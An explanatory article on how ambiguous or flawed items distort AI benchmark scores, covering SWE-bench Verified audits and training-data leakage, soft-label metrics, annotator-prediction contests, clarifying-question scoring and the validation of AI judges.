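Some of the 689 uncertain items would need unusual assumptions or divide experts, which suggests that they are ambiguous, with more than one defensible answer. Others were beyond the reviewers' expertise and may have correct answer keys.

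An ambiguous item can easily be mistaken for one with a wrong key, as one correction shows. The corrected question is about speculative decoding, in which a fast "draft" model proposes words and a "target" model accepts or rejects them. It asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used as both. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips run the draft and target steps differently and produce slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues classified this answer as incorrect and changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the algorithm's formula.

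They are right about the algorithm on paper. But the question presents the setup as a sanity check, and an engineer who ran that check on real hardware could well see a rate just below 1. Unless the wording specifies whether it means the theoretical or the measured rate, the revision has only replaced one reading with another. The point now goes to a model that answers "exactly 1" instead of one that answers "less than 1" for the original reason.

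On the text-only questions, the revised exam raised models' average accuracy by 7 to 10 points. The order of the seven models in the main results table stayed the same, apart from a tie that was broken:

| Model | Original exam | Revised exam | Original version of revised items | Revised version of the same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
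| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only items whose question or answer changed. On those items, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. The corrections did not change the ranking on the whole exam, but they reduced GPT-5.2's deficit to Gemini 3 Pro from 7.1 points to 4.9.

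Some of the gain may come from the procedure itself. Models helped identify bad items and propose repairs, so the new keys could favour answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Coding tests with unstated requirements

In a coding test, the answer key is usually a program. In SWE-bench, released in 2023, a model gets the description of a real bug or request from an open-source project and has to change the code to address it. Hidden tests check whether the change works and whether it breaks anything else. These tests come from the fix that the project's developers wrote, so they can depend on choices the developers made that the description doesn't mention.

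OpenAI had tried to remove such problems in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes a second audit, published in February 2026. It covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

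| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check functions that the description doesn't request | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for scores to rise.

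A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The task is to make a diagram-drawing component read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name, but the name isn't in the task description. A model could add full support for type hints under a different function name and fail with an import error before the tests checked any of its work. As with an ambiguous question, several answers are correct but only some are graded as correct.

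The tests for one task from sympy, a mathematics library, check more than the task description covers. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. According to the description, it misses the root 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, it leaves 0 out of the fifth roots of 17 × 17 when p is 17. The developers' fix also corrected two other problems, and the tests check all three, so a model that fixes only the reported problem fails.

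The sympy case is closer to a wrong answer key than to an ambiguous item, because the tests check for fixes to two problems that the request doesn't mention. A request to fix the missing root can't reasonably be read as asking for those fixes.

### How a leaked answer supplies the missing requirement

If a task description leaves out something the tests require, a model can still pass by guessing it or by having seen it before. SWE-bench tasks come from public code that many developers use for training, so a model may have seen the missing detail during training. In the score formula from the previous section, this exposure raises *q*, the rate at which a model chooses the answer key's interpretation, without making the model better at solving problems.

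OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 passed because it added the parameter from memory. Its written reasoning refers to Django introducing such a parameter around version 4.1, which the model may have learned from Django's public release notes rather than from the benchmark.

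OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. All three reproduced parts of some task descriptions or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, quoted a code comment word for word. The experiment showed that the models had seen some of the answers, but it did not measure how many points this added to their scores.

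A correct guess is stronger evidence of a leak when the answer was harder to guess. Suppose a fifth of models have seen a certain fix, and half of those reproduce an arbitrary function name from it. If only 1% of the other models would guess the name, a model that uses it has a 93% probability of having seen the fix. If 30% of the others would choose the name, the probability is only 29%. A name like `get_annotation` is fairly natural for a function that reads annotations, so a model that uses it may be following common naming habits.

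Ambiguity also makes leaked answers more useful. A capable model can complete a clearly described task without having seen the answer, so a leak gives it little advantage. But when a task has an arbitrary hidden requirement, having seen the answer may be the only practical way to pass. A benchmark with many such tasks will tend to rank models by how much of the benchmark they have seen.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark. When it ran the same leak check on Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The leak check doesn't show whether Pro's hidden tests are too narrow or too wide, and OpenAI reported no comparable audit of those tests.

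### Unstated methods in science tasks

Scientific data analysis involves many choices that a careful researcher would write down and a test question may leave out. BIXBench has 205 bioinformatics tasks. Experts re-reviewed 50 of them and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate issues. They classified 21 of the 24 as problems with the instructions. In several, an ordinary-looking phrase had two technical meanings:

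| Phrase in the task | Possible readings |
|---|---|
| "Benign" genetic variants | Only variants classed as benign, or also those classed as "likely benign" |
| "Sites" | Unique locations in the genome, or rows in the data file |
| "Proportion of DEGs" (genes whose activity differs between two groups) | The share of those genes that belong to a biological pathway, or the share of the pathway's genes that differ |
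| "KEGG enrichment" (a search for affected pathways) | A test of whether a selected list of genes overlaps a pathway, or a test that ranks all the genes |

Different readings of a task can produce different numbers, even when each is carried out perfectly. In other tasks, the wording was clear, but the reference program included a step that the instructions didn't mention. One task asked for genes whose activity differed between patients and a control group, and the program also adjusted for sex.

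The figure of 21 out of 24 depends partly on how one sorts such cases. Under Tu and colleagues' written rules, their AI auditor must attribute a problem to the instructions whenever it could lie in either the instructions or the reference program. Someone who thought the sex adjustment was a mistake would attribute it to the program. But the rule makes sense for most of these cases, since the program usually follows one valid reading of an incomplete request. At least one issue was a plain factual error in which a program counted the gene FAM138A as protein-coding, which it is not.

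Tu and colleagues suggest that test writers overlook these gaps because they already have a solution in mind, so their own choices seem obvious. Since an outside reader doesn't have that problem, the team gave five models each task's instructions, reference program and grading rules, and asked them to find inconsistencies. Between them, the models exactly identified 20 of the 24 issues, for under $15 in total. The best single model found 13. All five also noticed that one program silently dropped two samples from the data, a problem the human experts had not flagged.

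This approach is better suited to finding ambiguity than a search for questions that every model fails, because it looks for choices in the answer key that the question doesn't state. It also creates more work for experts, who had to decide which of the five models' 383 findings on the 50 tasks mattered. Many were duplicates or minor concerns. All five models missed one ambiguous phrase, "frequency ratio".

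Mismatches between instructions and grading can also be outright errors. In ScienceAgentBench, another test of data analysis, one task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for molecular structure, but the grading program searches the list for ordinary drug names such as "Foscarnet". An agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail, and no other reading of them makes sense of the grading. Tu and colleagues found this defect and 11 others that several rounds of human review had missed, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all 12.

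### What a cleaned test leaves out

A benchmark's makers can delete ambiguous items, but real users often send ambiguous requests. The pylint description is a typical bug report, and biologists ask colleagues for an "average density" without saying how to calculate it. A test that excludes all such requests could overstate how well a model will do at work.

This objection is right about the kind of request that deletion removes, but the original items didn't test how well a model handles such requests. A good assistant might respond to an unclear request by asking a question, stating an assumption or giving both results. The hidden tests for pylint give credit only for choosing the same function name as the developers, though a real maintainer would probably have accepted another. Deleting the item therefore removes an unfair penalty, and measuring how models deal with unclear requests would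 require a separate test.

Deleting uncertain items can also skew a test's mix of subjects. Among the items in Humanity's Last Exam that Zhai and colleagues did not accept at first, reviewers were uncertain about roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities, but in mathematics and biology they could usually decide whether an answer was right. A version without the uncertain items would therefore favour subjects whose answers are easy to verify, and a model strong in mathematics could rise in the rankings for that reason alone. Zhai and colleagues kept the 689 uncertain items as a separate set, with a note on why each is uncertain and what expertise could resolve it.

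Rewriting an ambiguous item keeps its topic but can make it more explicit than any real request. In one BIXBench task, experts added an instruction to report a difference as a decimal, not a percentage. The AI judge already accepted both, so the instruction made the question less natural without making the grading fairer. Accepting every defensible answer would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide which answers are defensible.

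Another option, which takes less work, is to keep the disputed items and report two scores. *PolyRoute* (2026) tests sorting messages into categories in 12 languages. Its answer key came from one family of AI models. A model from another family labelled all 322 test items without seeing the key and agreed with it on 313. The most common dispute was between "technical" and "other". A message about a payment problem caused by an outage, for example, could reasonably go in more than one category. The leaderboard gives one score for all the items and another for the 313 undisputed ones.

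Scoring models on both the whole test and the clear items alone can show whether a ranking depends on disputed items. In the earlier example, model X led model Y by 86.0% to 83.7% on the whole test, but Y would lead by 92% to 90% on the clear items. This comparison is only as reliable as the method for choosing the clear items. Two models may agree on an ambiguous item because they tend to interpret it the same way, or disagree on a clear but difficult item because one of them is wrong. If many difficult items are classed as disputed, the second score will come from items that are easier as well as clearer.

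## Scoring an answer against more than one reading

Test makers can also keep ambiguous items and change how they award points. Some researchers compare a model's probabilities with an item's soft label, while others ask the model to predict each annotator's choice. Others accept any defensible answer, or add enough context to leave only one reading.

### Comparing probabilities with a soft label

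With six annotators for "follows", four for "undecided" and none for "contradicts", the telescope item has the soft label (0.6, 0.4, 0). A model can also give a probability to each answer, and a score can then measure how far apart the two lists are. If pₖ is the share of annotators who chose answer k and qₖ is the model's probability for it, three common measures are:

Cross-entropy = −Σ pₖ log₂ qₖ

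Manhattan distance = Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ / mₖ), where mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ) / 2

Cross-entropy, Manhattan distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence each compare the model's probabilities for the possible answers with the shares of annotators who chose them. Lower is better for all three. Cross-entropy is high when the model gives little probability to an answer that many annotators chose. Manhattan distance adds up the absolute differences between the probability and the share for each answer, and runs from 0 to 2. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each set of numbers with the average of the two, and runs from 0 to 1.

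Here are four possible predictions for the telescope item. The ordinary mark depends only on whether the model's likeliest answer matches the key, "follows":

| Model's probabilities | Ordinary mark | Manhattan | Jensen-Shannon | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | Right | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| (1, 0, 0) | Right | 0.8 | 0.24 | Infinite |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.03 | 1.09 |
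| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | Right | 0.66 | 0.19 | 1.57 |

Only the model that is certain of "follows" gets the point. But by Manhattan distance, its probabilities are twice as far from the distribution of the annotators' answers as those of the model that slightly favours "undecided".

Cross-entropy is awkward to interpret because it doesn't reach zero on a divided item even when the prediction is perfect, and it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that one annotator chose, perhaps by accident. Plank also lists entropy correlation, which measures whether a model is less certain on the items that divide people. It ignores which answers the model spreads its probability over. A model that predicted (0, 0.4, 0.6) for the telescope item would have exactly the right entropy, though it would give most of its probability to "contradicts", which nobody chose.

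Jensen-Shannon divergence can make a poor prediction look nearly perfect. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative, soft accuracy, which adds up the smaller of pₖ and qₖ for each answer. When the probabilities sum to one, this equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance. The prediction (0.4, 0.6, 0) has a soft accuracy of 0.8, so it matches 80% of the annotators' distribution. Subtracting the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 1 gives the same prediction a score of 0.97. The paper proves that soft accuracy is never higher than this score.

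### Testing the scores themselves

Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 ways of training a model, using six metrics and six datasets. The datasets covered hate speech, offensive language, misogyny in Arabic, inference, moral sentiment and legal problems. Two of the simplest methods did best in most cases. One treats each annotator's label as a separate training example, so the telescope item would appear six times with "follows" and four times with "undecided". The other uses each item once, with the soft label as the target. Each of these two methods substantially outperformed training on majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric.

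The team then checked which metrics agree with experts. Eighteen practising lawyers read descriptions of real legal problems and compared pairs of predictions about which areas of law applied. The researchers ranked the training methods by the lawyers' choices and calculated how closely each metric's scores followed that ranking:

| Metric | Correlation, RoBERTa (smaller model) | Correlation, Llama 3 (larger model) |
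|---|---|---|
| Ordinary F₁ | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Soft F₁ | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Entropy correlation | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Soft F₁ extends soft accuracy to items that can have several labels at once. Kurniawan and colleagues recommend reporting it together with the Jensen-Shannon score. But their evidence for preferring soft metrics is thin. For RoBERTa, ordinary F₁ did about as well as soft F₁, and for Llama 3 none of the correlations was statistically significant. Each correlation was also computed from at most 13 training methods on a single dataset.

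### Predicting what each annotator will choose

A soft label doesn't record who chose what, so someone like Cleo, who always takes "with the telescope" to describe the man, is counted only as part of the 40%. The 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), a competition for systems that model disagreement, therefore had two tasks. In one, systems predicted each item's soft label. In the other, they received an annotator's ID and predicted that person's label.

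Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report the results for the 15 teams that submitted predictions. There were four datasets. For the two with categories, the error in the annotator task is the share of labels a system got wrong. For the two with rating scales, it is the average distance from the annotator's rating, as a share of the scale. The baseline gives every item the most frequent label:

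| Dataset | Items | Lowest error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in conversations, rated 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony in social media replies, nine languages | 18,778 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, rated −5 to 5 | 500 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| VariErr inference items | 500 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Irony was the hardest case. Only the winning system, Opt-ICL, did significantly better than the baseline, and it still got 29% of labels wrong. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the number of annotators (506) made the task difficult.

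The much lower errors on the last two datasets should be interpreted with some caution. The same four people labelled every item and also wrote explanations, which the three leading systems used as input. If a system's input includes an annotator's explanation for the item it is predicting, such as "the man may have had the telescope", the explanation almost reveals the label.

Opt-ICL came first overall in both tasks. Its developers further trained a language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, the model uses as many of that person's earlier labels as possible. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic information made almost no difference. But another team found that information about annotators' nationality and ethnicity improved its smaller model.

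The top three teams built their soft labels by predicting individual annotators' labels and combining the predictions. But every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't show how well these systems would predict new annotators' labels.

For the soft-label task, the organisers replaced cross-entropy, which earlier editions had used, with Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for rating scales. Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, so small errors are penalised less than large ones. For example, four annotators rated how similar "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" and gave −3, −1, 4 and 5. A system certain of −5 has a distance of 6.25, and one certain of 4 has a distance of 3.25. A system certain of 1 also gets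 3.25, although the closest rating any annotator gave was −1. When annotators split into two groups, a system can therefore score as well by predicting a compromise that nobody chose as by predicting one group's answer.

### Choosing whose judgments count

A system that can predict individual annotators' ratings can also combine those ratings in different proportions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) used this to let a developer decide whose judgments a classifier should follow. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with a certain racial mix. The system repeatedly draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a comment and combines the predictions into a verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

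When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments, they included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original dataset implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors. The new juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, though not that the new decisions were better. Using a majority vote also involves choosing whose judgments count, but nobody states that choice.

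The jurors' votes are predictions and can be wrong. The average error in predicting an individual juror's rating was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. A developer also can't reserve jury seats for people who attach "with" to the noun unless someone has identified those people.

Annotators who often disagree with others are also harder to predict. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. They measured how often each annotator disagreed with others on the same texts, then compared this with the error in predicting that annotator. When disagreement was one standard deviation higher, squared error was higher by 0.025 of the squared rating range, which is a squared error of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The error was not significantly related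 to how many labels an annotator had supplied, so collecting more labels from unusual annotators may not make them easier to predict.

This finding is correlational, and some of those annotators may have been careless, which would make them hard for any system to predict. The study also left out prompted language models, such as those that won LeWiDi, because early trials were expensive and brought no improvement. Still, an average over annotators can hide poor predictions for those in the minority. A system that predicts "follows" for all ten telescope annotators has an error rate of 40%, but it is right about six of them and wrong about all four who took the other view. Reporting the error separately for annotators who often disagree with the majority would show this difference.

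### What a good distance can hide

A soft label is a rough estimate when it comes from only a few annotators. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would choose "follows" and 40% "undecided", and a model predicts exactly those shares. If only four people label the item, the recorded share of "follows" can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The model's average Manhattan distance from the recorded label is then 0.41, even though its prediction is perfect. With ten annotators the average is 0.24, and with 100 it is about 0.08.

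With four annotators, a model that reverses the two shares has an average distance of 0.53. On a single item, it beats the perfect model about 18% of the time and ties with it another 35%. A test with many items can still rank the two models correctly, but the distance mostly reflects the small number of annotators.

If the same few people label every item, as four people did in two of the LeWiDi datasets, a system can get below this limit by learning their habits and predicting their particular labels. Its score then shows how well it has learned those people's habits, and may be a poor guide to how other readers would divide.

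A model can also score well without understanding the text by spreading its probability across the answers. In the table of telescope predictions, the model that gave each answer about a third was closer to the annotators on all three measures than the model certain of "follows". Yet it gave about a third of its probability to "contradicts", which neither reading supports, and it might give the same probabilities for every item in the test.

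*Rethinking Ground Truth*, by Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), would have benefited from a simple comparison. They had models answer five questions about 300 TikTok posts related to a German state election. For the two questions on which annotators mostly agreed, they scored the models against the majority label. For the other three, they compared the share of a model's five runs that produced a "yes" with the share of annotators who answered "yes". One of their measures, the Brier score, squares the difference between the two shares.

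The medium-sized Gemma 3 model scored 0.17 on whether a post was intolerant, and the largest scored 0.31, where lower is better. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models are not reliably better at matching divided opinion, though the largest Qwen model was the best of its family on two of the three disputed questions. A program that always answered "50%" could never score worse than 0.25 under the formula they describe, so it would have beaten the largest Gemma model on the two questions where that model scored above 0.25.

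One LeWiDi team came closer to testing whether uncertainty has the right cause. For each inference item, it generated 128 explanations with a language model and grouped them by whether they supported one another. It then used the spread across groups to help predict the soft label. The team tied for first place on the VariErr soft-label task. For the telescope item, a good set of explanations would include one group about how I saw the man and another about what he was carrying. But the competition scored only the final probabilities, so the explanations could have been wrong without directly lowering the team's score.

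Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, propose a broader set of requirements. A model should:

1. Recognise when an input has more than one valid answer.
2. Identify whether the cause is ambiguity, differing judgments of a clear meaning, or both.
3. Identify what in the input causes it.
4. Predict the different judgments accurately.
5. Match how common each judgment is.
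6. Represent minority views as well as dominant ones.
7. Convey all this without making the response hard to use.

The review covered 64 papers, and most of the work concentrated on the fourth requirement. No paper explicitly evaluated the second or the seventh. Only one, in which Liu and colleagues asked models to rewrite ambiguous sentences, explicitly tested the third. The review is indicative rather than exhaustive, and in most cases a single author classified each paper.

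The second requirement matters because the two causes call for different responses. The comment "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether it is hate speech, so a moderator may find it useful to know that 60% of people would say yes. If 60% of people choose one meaning of the telescope sentence, we still don't know which meaning the writer intended, so a test needs to reward a system for finding it.

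### Accepting several answers

The simplest change is to store every defensible answer and give a point for any of them. For the telescope item, "follows" and "undecided" would both be correct, and "contradicts" would be wrong. Response sets, which record all the options an annotator considers reasonable, apply the same idea to checking AI judges. Accepting any defensible answer removes the penalty for choosing the less popular reading, but it also gives full credit to a model that doesn't detect the ambiguity.

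*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) requires a model to find every plausible answer to a question and rewrite the question to fit each one. It uses 14,042 questions that people typed into Google, and more than half of those in the development and test sets have several answers. One example is when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November, so a full response gives both dates and explains which is which.

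The score balances two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the accepted answers that the model found:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that gives only 16 November has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F₁ is 0.67. A model that gives both dates and a wrong third one has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, so its F₁ is 0.8. The second model scores higher because it finds both readings, even though it also gives a wrong date, so F₁ may not suit someone who needs a reliable date.

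A stricter version of the score also checks the rewritten questions by comparing the words a model added or removed with those in the reference rewrite. An answer gets less credit if they don't match. This makes it harder to earn points by listing dates without stating what each one refers to, but a good rewrite in different words can also lose credit.

The list of accepted answers still depends on what the annotators found. Many ambiguities became apparent only after someone had searched Wikipedia, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know whether a list is complete. In the first stage of the work, the average F₁ between different annotators' lists was just 60.8 out of 100. In the training set, where only one person worked on each question, 47% had several answers, compared with 51% and 56% in the development and test sets, where two people searched and a third checked their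 work. A model that finds a valid answer the annotators missed loses precision, just as it would lose a point under a single key.

### Fixing the reading with added context

A test can supply the missing information instead of accepting several answers. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this for open-ended requests in *Contextualized Evaluations*. The best answer to "Is coffee good for you?", for example, depends on who is asking. They had language models write follow-up questions and possible replies, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes", and used these as context.

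Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of models under three conditions. In one, nobody saw the context. In another, the models answered without it but the judges saw it. In the third, both the models and the judges had it. Three people judged each of 100 queries per pair in every condition. The table shows the percentage of queries each model won, leaving out queries without a majority, with ties making up the rest:

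| Who saw the context | GPT-4o v. Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v. Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B v. Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40–49 | 59–38 | 39–54 |
| Judges only | 41–51 | 46–36 | 37–50 |
| Judges and models | 53–33 | 56–24 | 49–34 |

With human judges, the winner changed in two of the three pairs, but only when the models also received the context. The samples were small, and Gemini originally led GPT-4o by seven queries out of 82, so that result is better described as a near tie that became a clear win for GPT-4o.

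AI judges reacted more strongly to the context than people did. Giving it only to the AI judges changed the leader in all three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that AI judges explicitly check whether a response meets each stated condition, which magnifies small differences. People more often declared a tie when both responses fitted the context well.

Context also raised agreement among AI judges by about 3 to 11 percentage points. Agreement among human judges rose by about 3 to 9 points, but only the largest of those increases was statistically significant.

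The three conditions measure different abilities. When only the judges see the context, a model does well if its default assumptions happen to fit the imagined user. In the third condition, the model sees the context too, so the test measures how well it adapts to stated needs. A model could do this well and still make poor assumptions when a real user leaves out the details, so the third condition's score isn't a corrected version of the original score.

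Most of the added context also had little to do with choosing between meanings. GPT-4o classified only 1.9% of 3,580 queries from existing benchmarks as open to several interpretations (for example, "What is a transformer?"). It classified 18% as missing essential information and 76% as open-ended. For many queries, then, the judges mainly learned from the context what kind of answer the user would prefer.

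### Credit for asking

Under ordinary scoring, a model that asks what the user means earns nothing, because its question doesn't match any stored answer.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured how often models ask clarifying questions. They gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But more than 95% of responses typically contained an answer when the models were asked to answer the questions. The models that asked for clarification most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions rarer.

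The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it may be smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success at recognising ambiguity came from a tendency to say "ambiguous". The instruction to answer may have discouraged them from asking clarifying questions. Su and Cardie recorded such questions as a type of behaviour but gave no credit for them in the accuracy score. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by the time the study appeared, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

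AmbigQA already contains most of what is needed for a test that lets the model ask what the user meant. Each ambiguous question comes with several rewrites, each with its own answer. The test could secretly choose one rewrite as the user's meaning. If the model asked a relevant question, it would receive that rewrite and get a second chance to answer. The test would then mark the final answer and subtract a small penalty, c, for the interruption.

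Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time once it knows the intended meaning, and 60% of users intend the more popular reading. If it guesses that reading, its expected score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it asks first, its expected score is 0.9 − c, where c is the penalty for asking, so asking is better as long as c is below 0.36. On a clear question, the model would score 0.9 without asking, so asking only loses points. A model that asks about everything would do worse than one that asks only when it needs to.

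The penalty for asking, c, also determines how rare a reading can be and still be worth asking about. If 95% of users mean the same thing, guessing scores 0.855, and asking is better only if c is below 0.045. With a penalty of 0.1, the model should ask about the 60–40 question and answer the 95–5 one. A higher penalty would suit a search engine whose users want quick answers, and a lower one would suit an agent about to spend hours on a task it may have misunderstood.

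## Human and AI judges when the grading criteria can be read two ways

Graders can give the same answer different marks even when the question is clear, because they also have to interpret the marking instructions. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes such a case from the Thai bar exam. Three examiners and three AI judges marked the same answer and agreed on which citation the candidate had left out, but the regulations did not specify a mark for such an answer. One examiner marked it strictly, the other two put it in an upper band, and the AI judges put it in a middle band. The six split the same way on all three contested marks for that question.

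The AI judges' agreement score depends on whether the strict examiner's marks or the other two examiners' marks become the key. Both keys are consistent with the regulations.

### How developers check an AI judge

Developers usually test an AI judge against people before relying on it. They have several people rate each of a few hundred or thousand outputs, combine the ratings for each output into a gold label, and count how often the judge gives the same label. If agreement is high, they use the judge to rate outputs that no person has seen. The agreement rate depends on who the human raters are, as Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers showed, and on how they were allowed to answer.

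Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examined rating indeterminacy, in which one rater would consider several ratings correct depending on how they interpret the instructions. It can result from ambiguous output or a vague word in the instructions, such as "toxic". Because forced choice makes the rater pick only one of these ratings, Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a response set (every option the rater considers reasonable) instead.

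Suppose raters label the comment "Nice work, genius" as toxic or not toxic. It could be an insult or a joke between friends. Ten percent of raters accept only "toxic", 40% accept only "not toxic", and 50% accept both. If raters must choose one label, and those who accept both choose "toxic" one time in ten, then 15% of raters (10% + 5%) choose "toxic", even though 60% find it reasonable. Suppose a moderator removes comments that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. The moderator would remove this comment based on the response sets, which include every label each rater accepts, but keep it based on the forced choices.

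### From response sets to forced choices

Guerdan and colleagues describe this process with one equation:

O = F(Eθ*)

θ* lists the share of raters who would give each response set if they thought carefully. The error matrix E gives the probability that a rater who would carefully give one set reports another by mistake. The forced-choice matrix F gives the probability that a rater with a given set picks each option. O is the resulting share of raters who choose each option.

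If nobody makes a mistake, E changes nothing and only F matters. For the "genius" comment, θ* is (0.10, 0.40, 0.50) and F is:

| Option picked | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts only "not toxic" | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Toxic" | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "Not toxic" | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the "toxic" row by θ* gives 1 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.15, as before.

A developer can't run the calculation in reverse, from forced choices to response sets. If the developer knows only that 15% of raters chose "toxic", those 15% may accept only "toxic" while everyone else accepts only "not toxic", or every rater may accept both and pick "toxic" 15% of the time. The share who find "toxic" reasonable could therefore be anything from 15% to 100%, and collecting more forced choices would not narrow that range. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without rater error, a developer can recover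 the response sets from forced choices only if the task is "fully specified", with a separate option for every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

A tie-breaking instruction such as "if in doubt, choose toxic" is a partial fix. Raters who followed it would choose "toxic" 60% of the time, the figure the moderator needs. But someone who wanted to remove only comments that are toxic on every reading would need to separate the 10% who accept only "toxic" from the 50% who accept both, and the new labels would combine them.

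Response sets can also be wrong. Suppose 30% of the people who would accept both labels on careful thought overlook the insulting reading and report only "not toxic". The reported sets are then 10% "toxic" only, 55% "not toxic" only and 35% both. Only 45% of raters appear to find "toxic" reasonable, so the moderator keeps the comment after all. This oversight is plausible, since the inference annotators who could choose several labels usually chose only one.

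### How validation can pick the wrong judge

An AI judge also has to choose when it sees two reasonable answers, and it may do so differently from people. Suppose a developer runs two judges, M and N, many times on the "genius" comment, once with forced choice and once asking for response sets:

| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both | Picks "toxic" when forced | Finds "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
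| People | 10% | 40% | 50% | 15% | 60% |
| Judge M | 10% | 40% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| Judge N | 15% | 85% | 0% | 15% | 15% |

Judge M has the same response sets as people, but it picks "toxic" nine times in ten when both answers seem reasonable. Under forced choice, M's most common answer is "toxic" and the human majority's is "not toxic", so M fails the comparison and N passes. However, the moderator's rule would remove the comment based on the human response sets or M's and keep it based on N's, so the judge that passed validation leads to the opposite decision from the human one.

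Replacing the majority label with a soft label wouldn't help here, because N's forced choices match the human split of 15% to 85% exactly. The soft label preserves disagreement between raters, but not the answer each rater discarded when choosing only one.

Guerdan and colleagues tested for this effect in 11 rating tasks, on properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They used the standard agreement measures to select judges from nine commercial models, then checked how well those judges filtered outputs and estimated how common a property was. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets.

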